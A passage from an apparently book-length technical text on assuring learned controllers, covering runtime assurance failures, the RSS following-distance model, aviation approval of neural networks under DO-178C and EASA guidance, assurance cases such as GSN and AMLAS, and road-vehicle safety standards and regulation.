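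This record supports the principle of pairing a simple fallback with a controller that nobody can verify. It doesn't show how well such a system would work with a neural network, which might approach the limits far more often than a trained pilot does.

ASTM International has published F3269, a standard practice for runtime assurance of unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues report that its first version followed the Simplex architecture and that the second also permits other kinds of filter. The standard allows several fallbacks, such as separate ones for terrain, other aircraft and no-fly zones, and these can conflict. One research system deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it may enter a no-fly zone to avoid hitting the ground.

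### How runtime assurance fails

A monitor switches too late if its model overestimates what the fallback can do. Suppose the model sets a car's braking deceleration at 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the monitor can then wait until an obstacle is 40 m away before it brakes. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. A larger safety margin prevents this but causes more needless switching. The right margin depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Designers can accept many false alarms in lift doors, which only have to reopen, but fewer in a fighter aircraft, where a false alarm may end the mission or lead the pilot to turn off the protection.

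A wrong state estimate can make both the network and the monitor fail. TaxiNet often placed an aircraft at the centre of the taxiway when it was at the far left. A monitor that relied on TaxiNet's estimates would not intervene in those cases, so a monitor needs an independent sensor or a margin for estimation errors. A bad estimate can also make the fallback dangerous. If the F-16's navigation system failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its inputs and does not act if a subsystem it depends on has failed.

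Sometimes no fallback is safe. Auto GCAS must not activate during a landing, because a normal approach also leads to the ground, so pilots lose its protection in that phase. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and stop, a drone could fly to the nearest landing site, and a group of fixed-wing aircraft could circle until a person intervened. But a car in heavy traffic may have no free roadside, and if it stops in its lane, another car may hit it. A fallback for traffic therefore needs assumptions about what other drivers will do.

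### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules that makes such assumptions explicit. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance systems. RSS aims to ensure that an automated car never causes an accident, because no car can guarantee that it will never be in one. A car with others on all sides can't escape if one of them swerves into it.

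The simplest rule concerns two cars in the same lane. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time ρ and then brakes only as hard as it is guaranteed to. The minimum distance between them is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b_rear) − v_f²/(2b_front),

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b_rear is its weakest guaranteed braking, and b_front is the front car's strongest braking.

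Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3, b_rear = 4 and b_front = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 15.4 m and reaches 31.5 m/s before it brakes, then travels another 124.0 m while braking. The front car travels 56.3 m before it stops. The minimum distance is therefore about 83 m.

| Assumptions | Minimum distance | Time gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 83 m | 2.8 s |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 21 m | 0.7 s |
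| Response time of 1 s | 111 m | 3.7 s |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 64 m | 2.1 s |
| Front car could stop instantly | 139 m | 4.6 s |

Changing one assumption about the rear car's brakes cuts the required distance to a quarter. A car that keeps a 21 m gap can hit the front car at a relative speed of about 14 m/s if a wet road limits its braking to 4 m/s². The claim that a car "complies with RSS" therefore means little without the parameter values.

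A Simplex monitor can use this distance as its switching condition. The response time must then cover the interval between checks as well as the delay in sensing and braking. The invariant in Prebet and colleagues' highway proof also compares where the two cars would stop.

### Proper response and blame

When the distance becomes too short, RSS requires a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, then must brake at no less than *b_rear* until the distance is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than *b_front*. A car that fails to respond properly is to blame if a collision follows.

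RSS has a similar rule for sideways distance, and a situation counts as dangerous only if both distances are too short. Two cars side by side are always too close lengthways, so whether they are in danger depends on the sideways distance. If one drifts towards the other until that distance is also too short, both must stop moving towards each other. A car that carries on is to blame for any resulting collision, but the other car must still try to avoid the collision if it can do so without causing another one.

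Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if every car on a multi-lane road follows the rules. Two cars can collide only after their situation becomes dangerous, and from that moment the proper response keeps them apart until they are safe again. The proof considers cars in pairs. Each car computes the acceleration the rules allow it with respect to each neighbour and uses the lowest value, so the rules never contradict each other and are quick to check.

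At junctions, the rules for a single road would make a car on the main road slow down for every car approaching from the side, so RSS adds right-of-way rules. It also adds rules for pedestrians and for places with poor visibility.

A car that complies never hits the car in front, even if no other car complies, as long as the car in front doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. Other cars can still hit the compliant car. The model's definition of blame is only one interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, so a court could decide differently.

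### Proofs and standards

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) checks the same-lane rule case by case and shows that the gap between the cars is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X to prove the rules for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other, then carries the proofs over to program code and tests the code in simulation.

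IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, lists the kinds of foreseeable behaviour by other road users that safety models like RSS must make assumptions about, such as how hard a car in front may brake, but does not set values for them. Traffic recordings can help engineers choose these values. For example, if none of 3,000 recorded emergency stops exceeded 8 m/s², then by the 3/n rule up to about one in a thousand similar stops could still exceed it.

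### Objections to RSS

RSS assumes that the car knows where other road users are and how fast they are moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say perception must be validated separately, which redundant sensing makes feasible. They aim for one fatality per billion hours and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough. This is plausible if two sensing systems fail independently. If each runs for 100,000 hours without failing, its failure rate is probably below 3 in 100,000 hours, and the chance that both fail in the same hour is then about one in a billion. But fog or low sun can affect both systems at once, and the calculation doesn't hold when their failures are linked.

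The result depends on the parameters, and nobody can know exactly how hard the car in front can brake. In the 83 m example, if the front car brakes at 10 instead of 8 m/s², it stops 11 m earlier and the rear car hits it at up to 9.5 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails in such cases. They want regulators to set reasonable values, which could differ for wet or icy roads. Choosing them is still a judgement about acceptable risk, but the formula opens that judgement to public debate.

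Cautious values can also make an automated car impractical in dense traffic. Many drivers learn to keep a gap of two seconds, or 60 m at 30 m/s. If the automated car leaves 83 m, other drivers will move into the gap and it will have to drop back repeatedly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made useful driving an explicit goal and argue that an automated car can keep a shorter distance because it can respond faster and brake harder than a typical human driver. With guaranteed braking of 8 m/s², the gap falls to 0.7 s, which would be short enough for almost any traffic, but such braking depends on good brakes and a dry road.

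## Getting a learned function approved in aviation

Before an aircraft system can enter service, a regulator has to accept the evidence that it is safe. For software, much of that evidence concerns how engineers specified, wrote and tested the program, and they can't provide it in the same form for a trained network.

### What software approval requires today

The usual route to approval follows two industry standards, ARP4754 for the development of aircraft systems and DO-178C for their software. Neither is law, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept DO-178C as a way to comply with their regulations.

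Engineers first identify the worst effect a failure could have. That effect sets the design assurance level, which determines how much checking the software needs.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | Structural coverage that tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision shown to affect the outcome |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision taken both ways |
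| C | Major | 62 | Each statement run |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | None | 0 | None |

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. Suppose a program warns the pilot if an intruder is near and closing. One test with both conditions true runs the warning statement, which is enough for level C. Level B also needs a test in which the program gives no warning. Level A needs three tests: one with both conditions true, and one with each condition false in turn.

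Engineers also have to trace requirements to code and back. This reveals required functions that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for. Test coverage supports this check, because a line that no requirement-based test runs is either unnecessary or evidence of a missing requirement. At level D, the links don't have to extend down to the code.

Under DO-178C, Level A software gets the most scrutiny, but the level does not correspond to a failure rate. Nobody measures whether Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

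### Why a trained network fits badly

A network's code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and every input passes through all of it. A single test can therefore reach 100% code coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. But that test exercises only one pattern of active and inactive neurons, and an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ such patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

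Neural networks also lack traceability to requirements. A programmer can say which requirement a line of ordinary code implements, but each weight in a network comes from training on the whole dataset. According to slides by Collins Aerospace (2023), an avionics maker, neither the neurons and weights nor the individual lines of code that implement the network represent design choices traceable to specific requirements. The usual checks for unintended behaviour therefore reveal almost nothing, although a network may well have such behaviour.

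### The W-shaped process

EASA's answer is learning assurance, a set of planned steps meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network works well enough on new data. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning adds a second V, so the whole process forms a W. Its main steps are:

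1. **Operational design domain.** Developers state the conditions in which the function must work. For a taxiing network such as TaxiNet, these might include the runway markings, the light, the weather and the aircraft's possible positions.
2. **Data.** They assemble separate datasets for training, tuning and final testing, check the labels, and show that the data cover the domain. A review at this step should catch gaps such as the shortage of TaxiNet test images from the outer positions.
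3. **Training.** They record the data, settings and tools behind each version of the network, so that an auditor can trace a fault to its source. If they claim that the training process itself ensures safety, they also have to qualify the training tools. EASA prefers evidence about the finished network.
4. **Model verification.** They measure performance on independent data, test the effect of small input changes, and put a number on how much worse the network might do in service.
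5. **Implementation.** They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not degraded it. A later change of processor needs a new assessment of what to recheck.
6. **Integration.** They check the network inside the complete system. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers can't fully judge whether the installed network matches the trained one by examining individual software or hardware items.

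The number in step 4 is a generalisation bound. With 95% confidence, a network's true error rate is at most √(ln 20/(2n)) above its error rate on n independent test images. With 10,000 images this margin is 1.2 percentage points, and making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many images.

A bound based on the training data is harder to obtain because it has to allow for every network that training could have produced. Under the simplest such bound, a network whose weights take up k bits needs about 0.35k/m² examples for a margin of m. The docking controller from the competition has about 68,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, it would need about 7.5 billion examples for a margin of one percentage point. More refined bounds require fewer examples, but using a separate test set is usually easier.

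### Where proofs can supply evidence

EASA and Collins Aerospace studied formal methods for these steps in a joint project, ForMuLA, which reported in 2023. Their example network estimates the remaining life of a bearing in aircraft equipment. Its requirements can be stated exactly. A little sensor noise should not change the estimate much, and signs of more wear should not lengthen the predicted life. A network verifier can check both requirements over whole regions of inputs, which gives stronger evidence for model verification than any number of test points.

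ForMuLA's example has no closed loop because the estimate does not control the bearing. For a controller, the methods described so far could also help at other steps.

| Step | What formal methods can add | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain and requirements | A proved control envelope gives an exact requirement for the network | Many machines have no known envelope |
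| Data | Counterexamples show where examples are missing | Whether images represent real operation |
| Training | Training on verified bounds makes a later proof easier | The finished network still needs verification |
| Model verification | Proof that a property holds throughout a region | Large networks, and tasks that nobody can specify |
| Implementation | Proof that rounding errors stay within a bound | Hardware faults |
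| Integration | Closed-loop proof, with a monitor for its assumptions | Whether the plant model is accurate |

The limitation in the data row is probably the most serious one for vision systems. Whether a dataset represents the operational domain is an empirical question, and EASA funded a separate research project, MLEAP, on methods for assessing this. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal methods as one of several techniques being explored as acceptable evidence.

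### What is binding in late 2026

In Europe, the AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It amended the EU's basic aviation regulation, so its requirements for high-risk systems are to reach aviation through EASA's own rules. EASA's first proposal for such rules, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026) and contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. Public comments closed in March 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that in September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, according to the announcement reprinted in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

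EASA also classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems act under a person's supervision, and level 3 systems may act with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, so an advisory tool at level 1 could still need assurance level B if bad advice were hazardous enough.

EASA's concept papers on learning assurance are guidance. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 3 that adds level 3, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, with comments due by 12 August. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA currently accepts only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and none at assurance levels A or B.

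The FAA has no equivalent rulebook. Its existing regulations require that a system perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard, whatever technology it uses. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a strategy published in 2024, separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and recommends starting with lower-risk uses. The agency settles new questions project by project in documents called issue papers. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no draft certification policy of any kind.

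A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a common standard for both sides of the Atlantic, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. According to SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presentation, the first issue covers only non-adaptive networks trained by supervised learning, up to assurance level C. It excludes information security and human factors. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

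| Document | Status in late 2026 | Scope for learned functions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | High-risk AI; reaches aviation through EASA's rules |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | AI levels 1 and 2; supervised and unsupervised learning |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | AI levels 1 and 2; initially supervised learning up to assurance level C |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Draft guidance | Adds AI level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
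| FAA roadmap | Strategy | Fixed networks and lower-risk uses first |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft standard | Fixed networks, supervised learning, up to assurance level C |

An applicant today is therefore bound by the ordinary airworthiness regulations and whatever terms it agrees with the regulator for its own project.

The new standard covers only supervised learning, which excludes many of the controllers in the verification literature. For example, the networks that steered the racing car through corridors were trained by reinforcement learning, which the standard leaves to a second issue. EUROCAE expects to finish a study of the gaps in June 2027. Networks that copy an existing decision rule fit better, such as the balancing robot's network, which imitates a planning algorithm, and the networks trained on the ACAS Xu table.

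Both regulators have reservations about the draft, so publishing it won't settle everything. EASA worries that it will come too late for its rulemaking. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for characteristics such as expected error, statistical confidence and sensitivity to input changes, and then show that the deployed system meets them. A network verifier could bound the sensitivity directly. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the two agencies agreed in June 2026 to harmonise how they approve advanced technologies.

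### Approvals and trials so far

The furthest documented step towards approval is for a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. The function is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can satisfy the regulations for several types of equipment. The issue paper establishes an agreed method of compliance, but the equipment still needs approval.

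The choice of function made the task easier. Level D removes the two largest obstacles because it requires neither structural coverage nor links from requirements to code. The older algorithm presumably also provides a correct answer for any test input, and a camera system has no such reference.

Researchers have gone one level higher without seeking approval. Christensen and colleagues cite a runway sign classifier as evidence that a learned function can fit existing processes up to level C. The design uses two dissimilar networks, because ARP4754 allows two independent level D components to replace one at level C. But two networks trained on similar images may both misread the same worn sign, so the developers have to show that the networks' errors are independent. EASA might also object, since it does not assign a network a lower level merely because it is part of a larger system.

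Vision-based landing has reached flight tests. Daedalean, a Swiss company, worked with the FAA on a network that finds the runway in camera images and guides the pilot of a small aircraft, as a backup to GPS and other navigation. In the tests, the network identified runways both in and outside its training data, according to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*. The project also tried out the W-shaped process.

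Approval of learned functions has lagged well behind commercial plans. Daedalean planned level C certification for traffic detection and landing guidance in 2023, and level B for emergency automatic landing in 2024. Both dates passed before EASA had formally approved any learned function. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's September 2026 summary of its AI work lists no approved product. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw wrote in *ML meets aerospace* (2024) that commercial aircraft carried no AI components, even in their entertainment systems.

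Whether the ACAS X family counts as AI depends on the definition. The FAA's roadmap describes it as an existing use of machine learning because an optimisation produced its decision tables. Like a neural network's weights, the table entries were not written by hand, but engineers can look up what the system will do in any given state.

### Whether any evidence could support level A

EASA and the draft standard both exclude functions whose failure could directly cause a crash. Supporters of a more open approach, such as an engineer quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, would verify each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it uses a neural network. Conventional level A software also passes on a finite number of tests, but traceability and coverage help engineers find behaviour that those tests missed. Engineers need another way to find such behaviour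 in a neural network.

More testing alone can't get a learned function approved, because the 3/n rule requires far too many failure-free hours. Images from the same flight also resemble each other, so a large test set is weaker evidence than its size suggests. A camera taking ten images per second collects 36,000 in an hour, but they may cover only one kind of weather and two airports. Christensen and colleagues conclude that no finite test set can certify correctness across a large input space.

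Their safety net corrects the network at every grid point where it differs from the lookup table. If the table is the specification, this amounts to an exhaustive test. It is a strong argument for level A, but only for functions that have such a table and few inputs.

The method may also need more memory than the aircraft has. The VerticalCAS grid has about 36 million points, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full collision avoidance systems have state spaces up to 10,000 times as large as the simplified versions'. At that upper estimate, the grid would have 360 billion points. One processor could check them in about a week at 1.58 microseconds per decision, the speed Boniol and colleagues measured for the ACAS Xu networks. If the network were wrong at 2.23% of the points, as it was for VerticalCAS, the system would need about 8 billion corrections. A current flight management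 computer has 512 MB of memory, which is about half a bit per correction.

A network that reproduced the table perfectly would still need closed-loop analysis. Proofs over continuous regions don't require rounding the state to a grid and can cover the closed loop, but so far they have been limited to small networks and simplified plants.

With runtime assurance, ARP4754 can allow the network a lower assurance level, though no lower than C, if an independent monitor and fallback meet level A. This is probably the most realistic route for a learned controller in a critical function, provided that a safe fallback exists and the monitor has independent sensing.

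The FAA is also funding work on level A itself. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), an FAA study by GE researchers, uses an approach called Overarching Properties. The applicant argues that the stated intent is right, that the implementation meets it, and that anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm. This argument replaces completing a fixed list of process objectives. The last claim will probably be the hardest to establish for a network, since nobody can say which of its weights are extra.

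## Assurance cases and safety standards for road vehicles

The runway alignment study in the previous section builds an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers also call it a safety case when its main claim is about safety. Standards for nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already require such arguments, and the United Nations rules for driverless vehicles adopted in June 2026 rely on them heavily.

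### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the usual way to draw an assurance case. A goal is a claim, drawn as a rectangle. A strategy explains how smaller goals together support a larger one. Engineers keep splitting goals until each of the smallest has a solution, which is evidence such as a test report or a proof. They also attach the context in which a goal holds, the assumptions it depends on and the justifications for their choices. A diamond marks a goal that still needs support.

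Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, built an assurance case for the hybrid ACAS Xu controller, in which stored table entries replace the neural network wherever the two might disagree. The full argument has 120 elements. The table condenses it in GSN terms and states the main assumptions.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The hybrid controller is safe enough to replace the lookup table |
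| Context | One intruder at the same altitude |
| Strategy | Treat the table as the specification and show that the controller matches it |
| Goal 2 (supports goal 1) | Network and stored entries together match the table |
| Goal 3 (supports goal 2) | The network matches the table wherever it is in charge. Solution: formal verification of 304,000 boxes of states |
| Goal 4 (supports goal 2) | The controller uses the stored entries everywhere else. Solution: conventional software verification |
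| Assumption A | The table itself keeps aircraft apart |
| Assumption B | The two speeds checked, 438 ft/s for the ownship and 414 ft/s for the intruder, represent the worst case |
| Assumption C | The sensors are accurate and the aircraft follows the advisories |

Each box covers a small range of distances, bearings and headings. A fast verifier settled many boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower solvers took another 48 to 63 hours on the rest, depending on the network.

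In 87% of the boxes, the table gives a single advisory, so the network must give the same one to match. The requirement is weaker in the other boxes, which lie on a border between advisories. There, the network counts as matching if it gives any advisory that the table gives at one of the box's corners.

Damour and colleagues defend assumption B by saying that slower aircraft mostly receive similar advisories. Covering all speeds would mean checking about 36.8 billion boxes, which would take over 600 years at the same rate. The assumption deserves scrutiny because Bak and Tran found that near collisions under the prototype networks depended strongly on the two aircraft's speeds.

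Assumption A is even more important, because a controller that copies the table also copies any faults in it. A closed-loop proof for the hybrid controller could replace this assumption with evidence. Damour and colleagues planned a reachability analysis for this purpose, and had already compared the hybrid controller with the table in simulated encounters.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

Writing 120 elements from scratch for every system would be slow, so engineers reuse argument patterns. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide patterns for learned components and a six-stage process for producing the evidence. One of their examples is a pedestrian detector in a car:

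1. Scoping. Engineers decide what the vehicle needs from the component. When the car is 50 m from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions.
2. Safety requirements. They turn this into measurable targets, such as detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and placing them within 5 pixels of their true position, in all expected lighting and whatever their pose. Experts or simulations then check that a detector meeting these targets would make the car safe.
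3. Data. They specify which images they need, including night scenes lit by headlights or street lamps, and how to label a partly hidden pedestrian. They keep a separate verification set away from the developers.
4. Learning. They train the network, test it on internal data and record the reasons for their choices.
5. Verification. A sufficiently independent team checks every requirement by testing, formal verification or both.
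6. Deployment. They install the network in the car, test it in realistic scenarios and monitor the assumptions. If the evidence covers only daylight, for example, the car must notice when it gets dark and hand control to a driver.

The process produces 34 pieces of evidence, and if any stage fails, the engineers may have to return to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to a pedestrian emergency brake running in a simulator.

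The vehicle can also compensate for some of the detector's errors. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using the majority result from several consecutive frames. If each result were correct 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of five would be correct 94% of the time. But a pedestrian in dark clothing may be hard to see in all five frames, in which case voting hardly helps.

A closed-loop proof can support the 50 m requirement. The car in the earlier braking example needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, so detection at 50 m leaves half a second to react. AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that its requirements are correct, and the proof provides evidence for that assumption. The proof doesn't show that the detector will find the pedestrian. If the accuracy target of 0.93 refers to the share of pedestrians detected, the detector may miss 7 in 100.

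For a controller network, a proof can also serve as evidence in stage 5. With VerSAILLE, the proved control envelope justifies the requirement, and the network verifier shows that the network meets it. The AMLAS pattern also requires a justification that the formal property captures the original requirement, and an argument that the formal model accurately represents the network and its surroundings. Hawkins and colleagues leave this last argument undeveloped, although it is often the weakest part of a closed-loop proof. A safety case for the small racing car should have failed on this argument, because the lidar model left out reflections from shiny surfaces.

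AMLAS was written mainly for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to controllers trained by trial and error, with a delivery vehicle as the example. One complication is that the reward function determines which states the vehicle explores, so choices made in the learning stage also affect the data.

### Can a safety case be trusted?

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After advising the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, she examined how regulators use safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). The main objection is confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them. Leveson (2014) wrote on a mailing list that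 most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect for this reason. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Chris Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

Critics also object to arguments written after the design is finished, when a serious flaw is expensive to fix. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had been flying for over thirty years when contractors prepared its safety case. A Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry partly blamed the safety case and described a "culture of paper safety", according to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*.

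Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that engineers don't have to leave the safety case until the end, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. Under AMLAS, which Habli and Hawkins helped to write, engineers build the argument alongside the component, so they have a chance to change the design. This doesn't make them more sceptical of the design, however.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want engineers to search for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. They also suggest writing a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. They regard competent outside reviewers as a good defence against bias, but note that reviewers usually arrive late.

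In the ACAS Xu argument, a defeater for assumption B would be "unless a faster intruder produces a worse encounter". The engineers could answer it by verifying more speeds or by restricting where the aircraft flies. They can record any remaining doubt as a residual risk that somebody has to accept. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that the case has failed if the doubt is significant and nobody can remove or reduce it.

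In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers record defeaters (objections to an assurance case) inconsistently, which makes it easier to game an audit by listing only objections that are easy to answer. They propose a standard card that records who raised the objection, why it matters, where it applies and what risk remains after the response. They have tried the card on two case studies, so it is too early to say whether it leads to safer systems.

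The hardest question is how much confidence a finished argument deserves. If an argument needs all 120 of its steps to be right, and each independently has a 99% chance, the whole argument has only a 30% chance of being right. In practice, the steps are rarely independent, and the 99% would usually be a guess. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) cites Bloomfield and Rushby's view that no single number can express confidence in a case. They offer ways to weigh the evidence but set no threshold for accepting it, leaving that decision to the developer and the regulator.

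### What the road standards cover

ISO 26262 deals with faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including design errors in software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development must be. The standard also requires a safety case.

A learned detector can miss a pedestrian even when every component works as designed. Zeller argues in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* that checking for failures is therefore not enough. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by the limits of a working function or by foreseeable misuse. It requires developers to reduce the risk from known conditions that trigger such hazards and to search for unknown ones.

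ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers AI elements in series-production road vehicles. It addresses inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and describes properties that can support a safety claim. ISO notes that the document focuses on machine learning in general and doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

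UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety case of an entire automated vehicle. It lists topics that the safety case must address, from perception to maintenance. It also requires independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving performance.

| Standard | The camera fails and its image freezes | A working detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing |
|---|---|---|
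| ISO 26262 | Should catch it, by requiring the car to detect the fault and respond safely | Would not catch it, because nothing has failed |
| ISO 21448 | Leaves it to ISO 26262 | Should catch it, if the developers look for this condition |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Leaves it to ISO 26262, since the camera is not an AI element | Should catch it, if the data requirements include such pedestrians |
| UL 4600 | Should catch it, if the assessor notices that the argument omits the fault | Should catch it, if the assessor asks for evidence on such pedestrians |

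A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows why the distinction matters. An Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from a crossing, while the safety driver was not watching the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 s before the impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing there. Checks for hardware faults would have found nothing wrong, but an analysis under ISO 21448 should have covered people crossing away from crossings.

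### The law in late 2026

These standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. On 24 June 2026, the UN body for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules are due to take effect in January 2027.

The UN's rules for driverless vehicles will require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system and structured evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Manufacturers must also fit a data recorder and report on how the vehicles perform in service. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal, lists simulation, track tests and road tests, plus a safety case for the entire driving task. According to a session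 report on GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group explained at a March meeting that the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests.

The legal effect differs between countries. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports two votes on identical rules, one under each of two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a country must accept vehicles approved in another member country without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, under which a country that votes for a regulation has to start its own process for adopting it but doesn't have to complete it.

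In the European Union, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. Since 2022 the EU has had specific approval rules for fully automated vehicles, originally limited to small production runs. These rules already require an audited safety management system and in-service reports. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are to be applied to vehicles through the sector's own legislation, as in aviation.

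In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve designs before sale. Most of those standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, not how well a computer drives. The federal regulator collects crash reports and can order a recall if it finds a defect, while states such as California issue permits for driverless operation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the UN safety case as an argument that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. US federal law does not currently require companies to write one, though Congress or the regulator could make it compulsory.

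None of these regimes requires a formal proof that the vehicle is safe. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software for its two highest integrity levels but doesn't require it, and AMLAS accepts testing alone. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy the UN rules without any of the closed-loop methods described so far. A proof would still help where the safety case includes a precise claim, for example that the car can always stop in time under RSS's assumptions about other drivers.

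### What driverless operators have published

Several companies have described their safety cases. Uber's self-driving unit published a framework in GSN in 2019, after the Tempe crash, and the truck developer Aurora published one in 2021. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, explained in 2023 how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These documents give the claims and the general approach but little of the evidence. Aurora announced in 2025 that it had completed its safety case and was starting driverless truck trips in Texas, but outsiders could not check whether the evidence supported the claims.

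A robotaxi accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows where a safety argument can fail. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Engineers hired by Cruise's lawyers found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had not detected that she was underneath.

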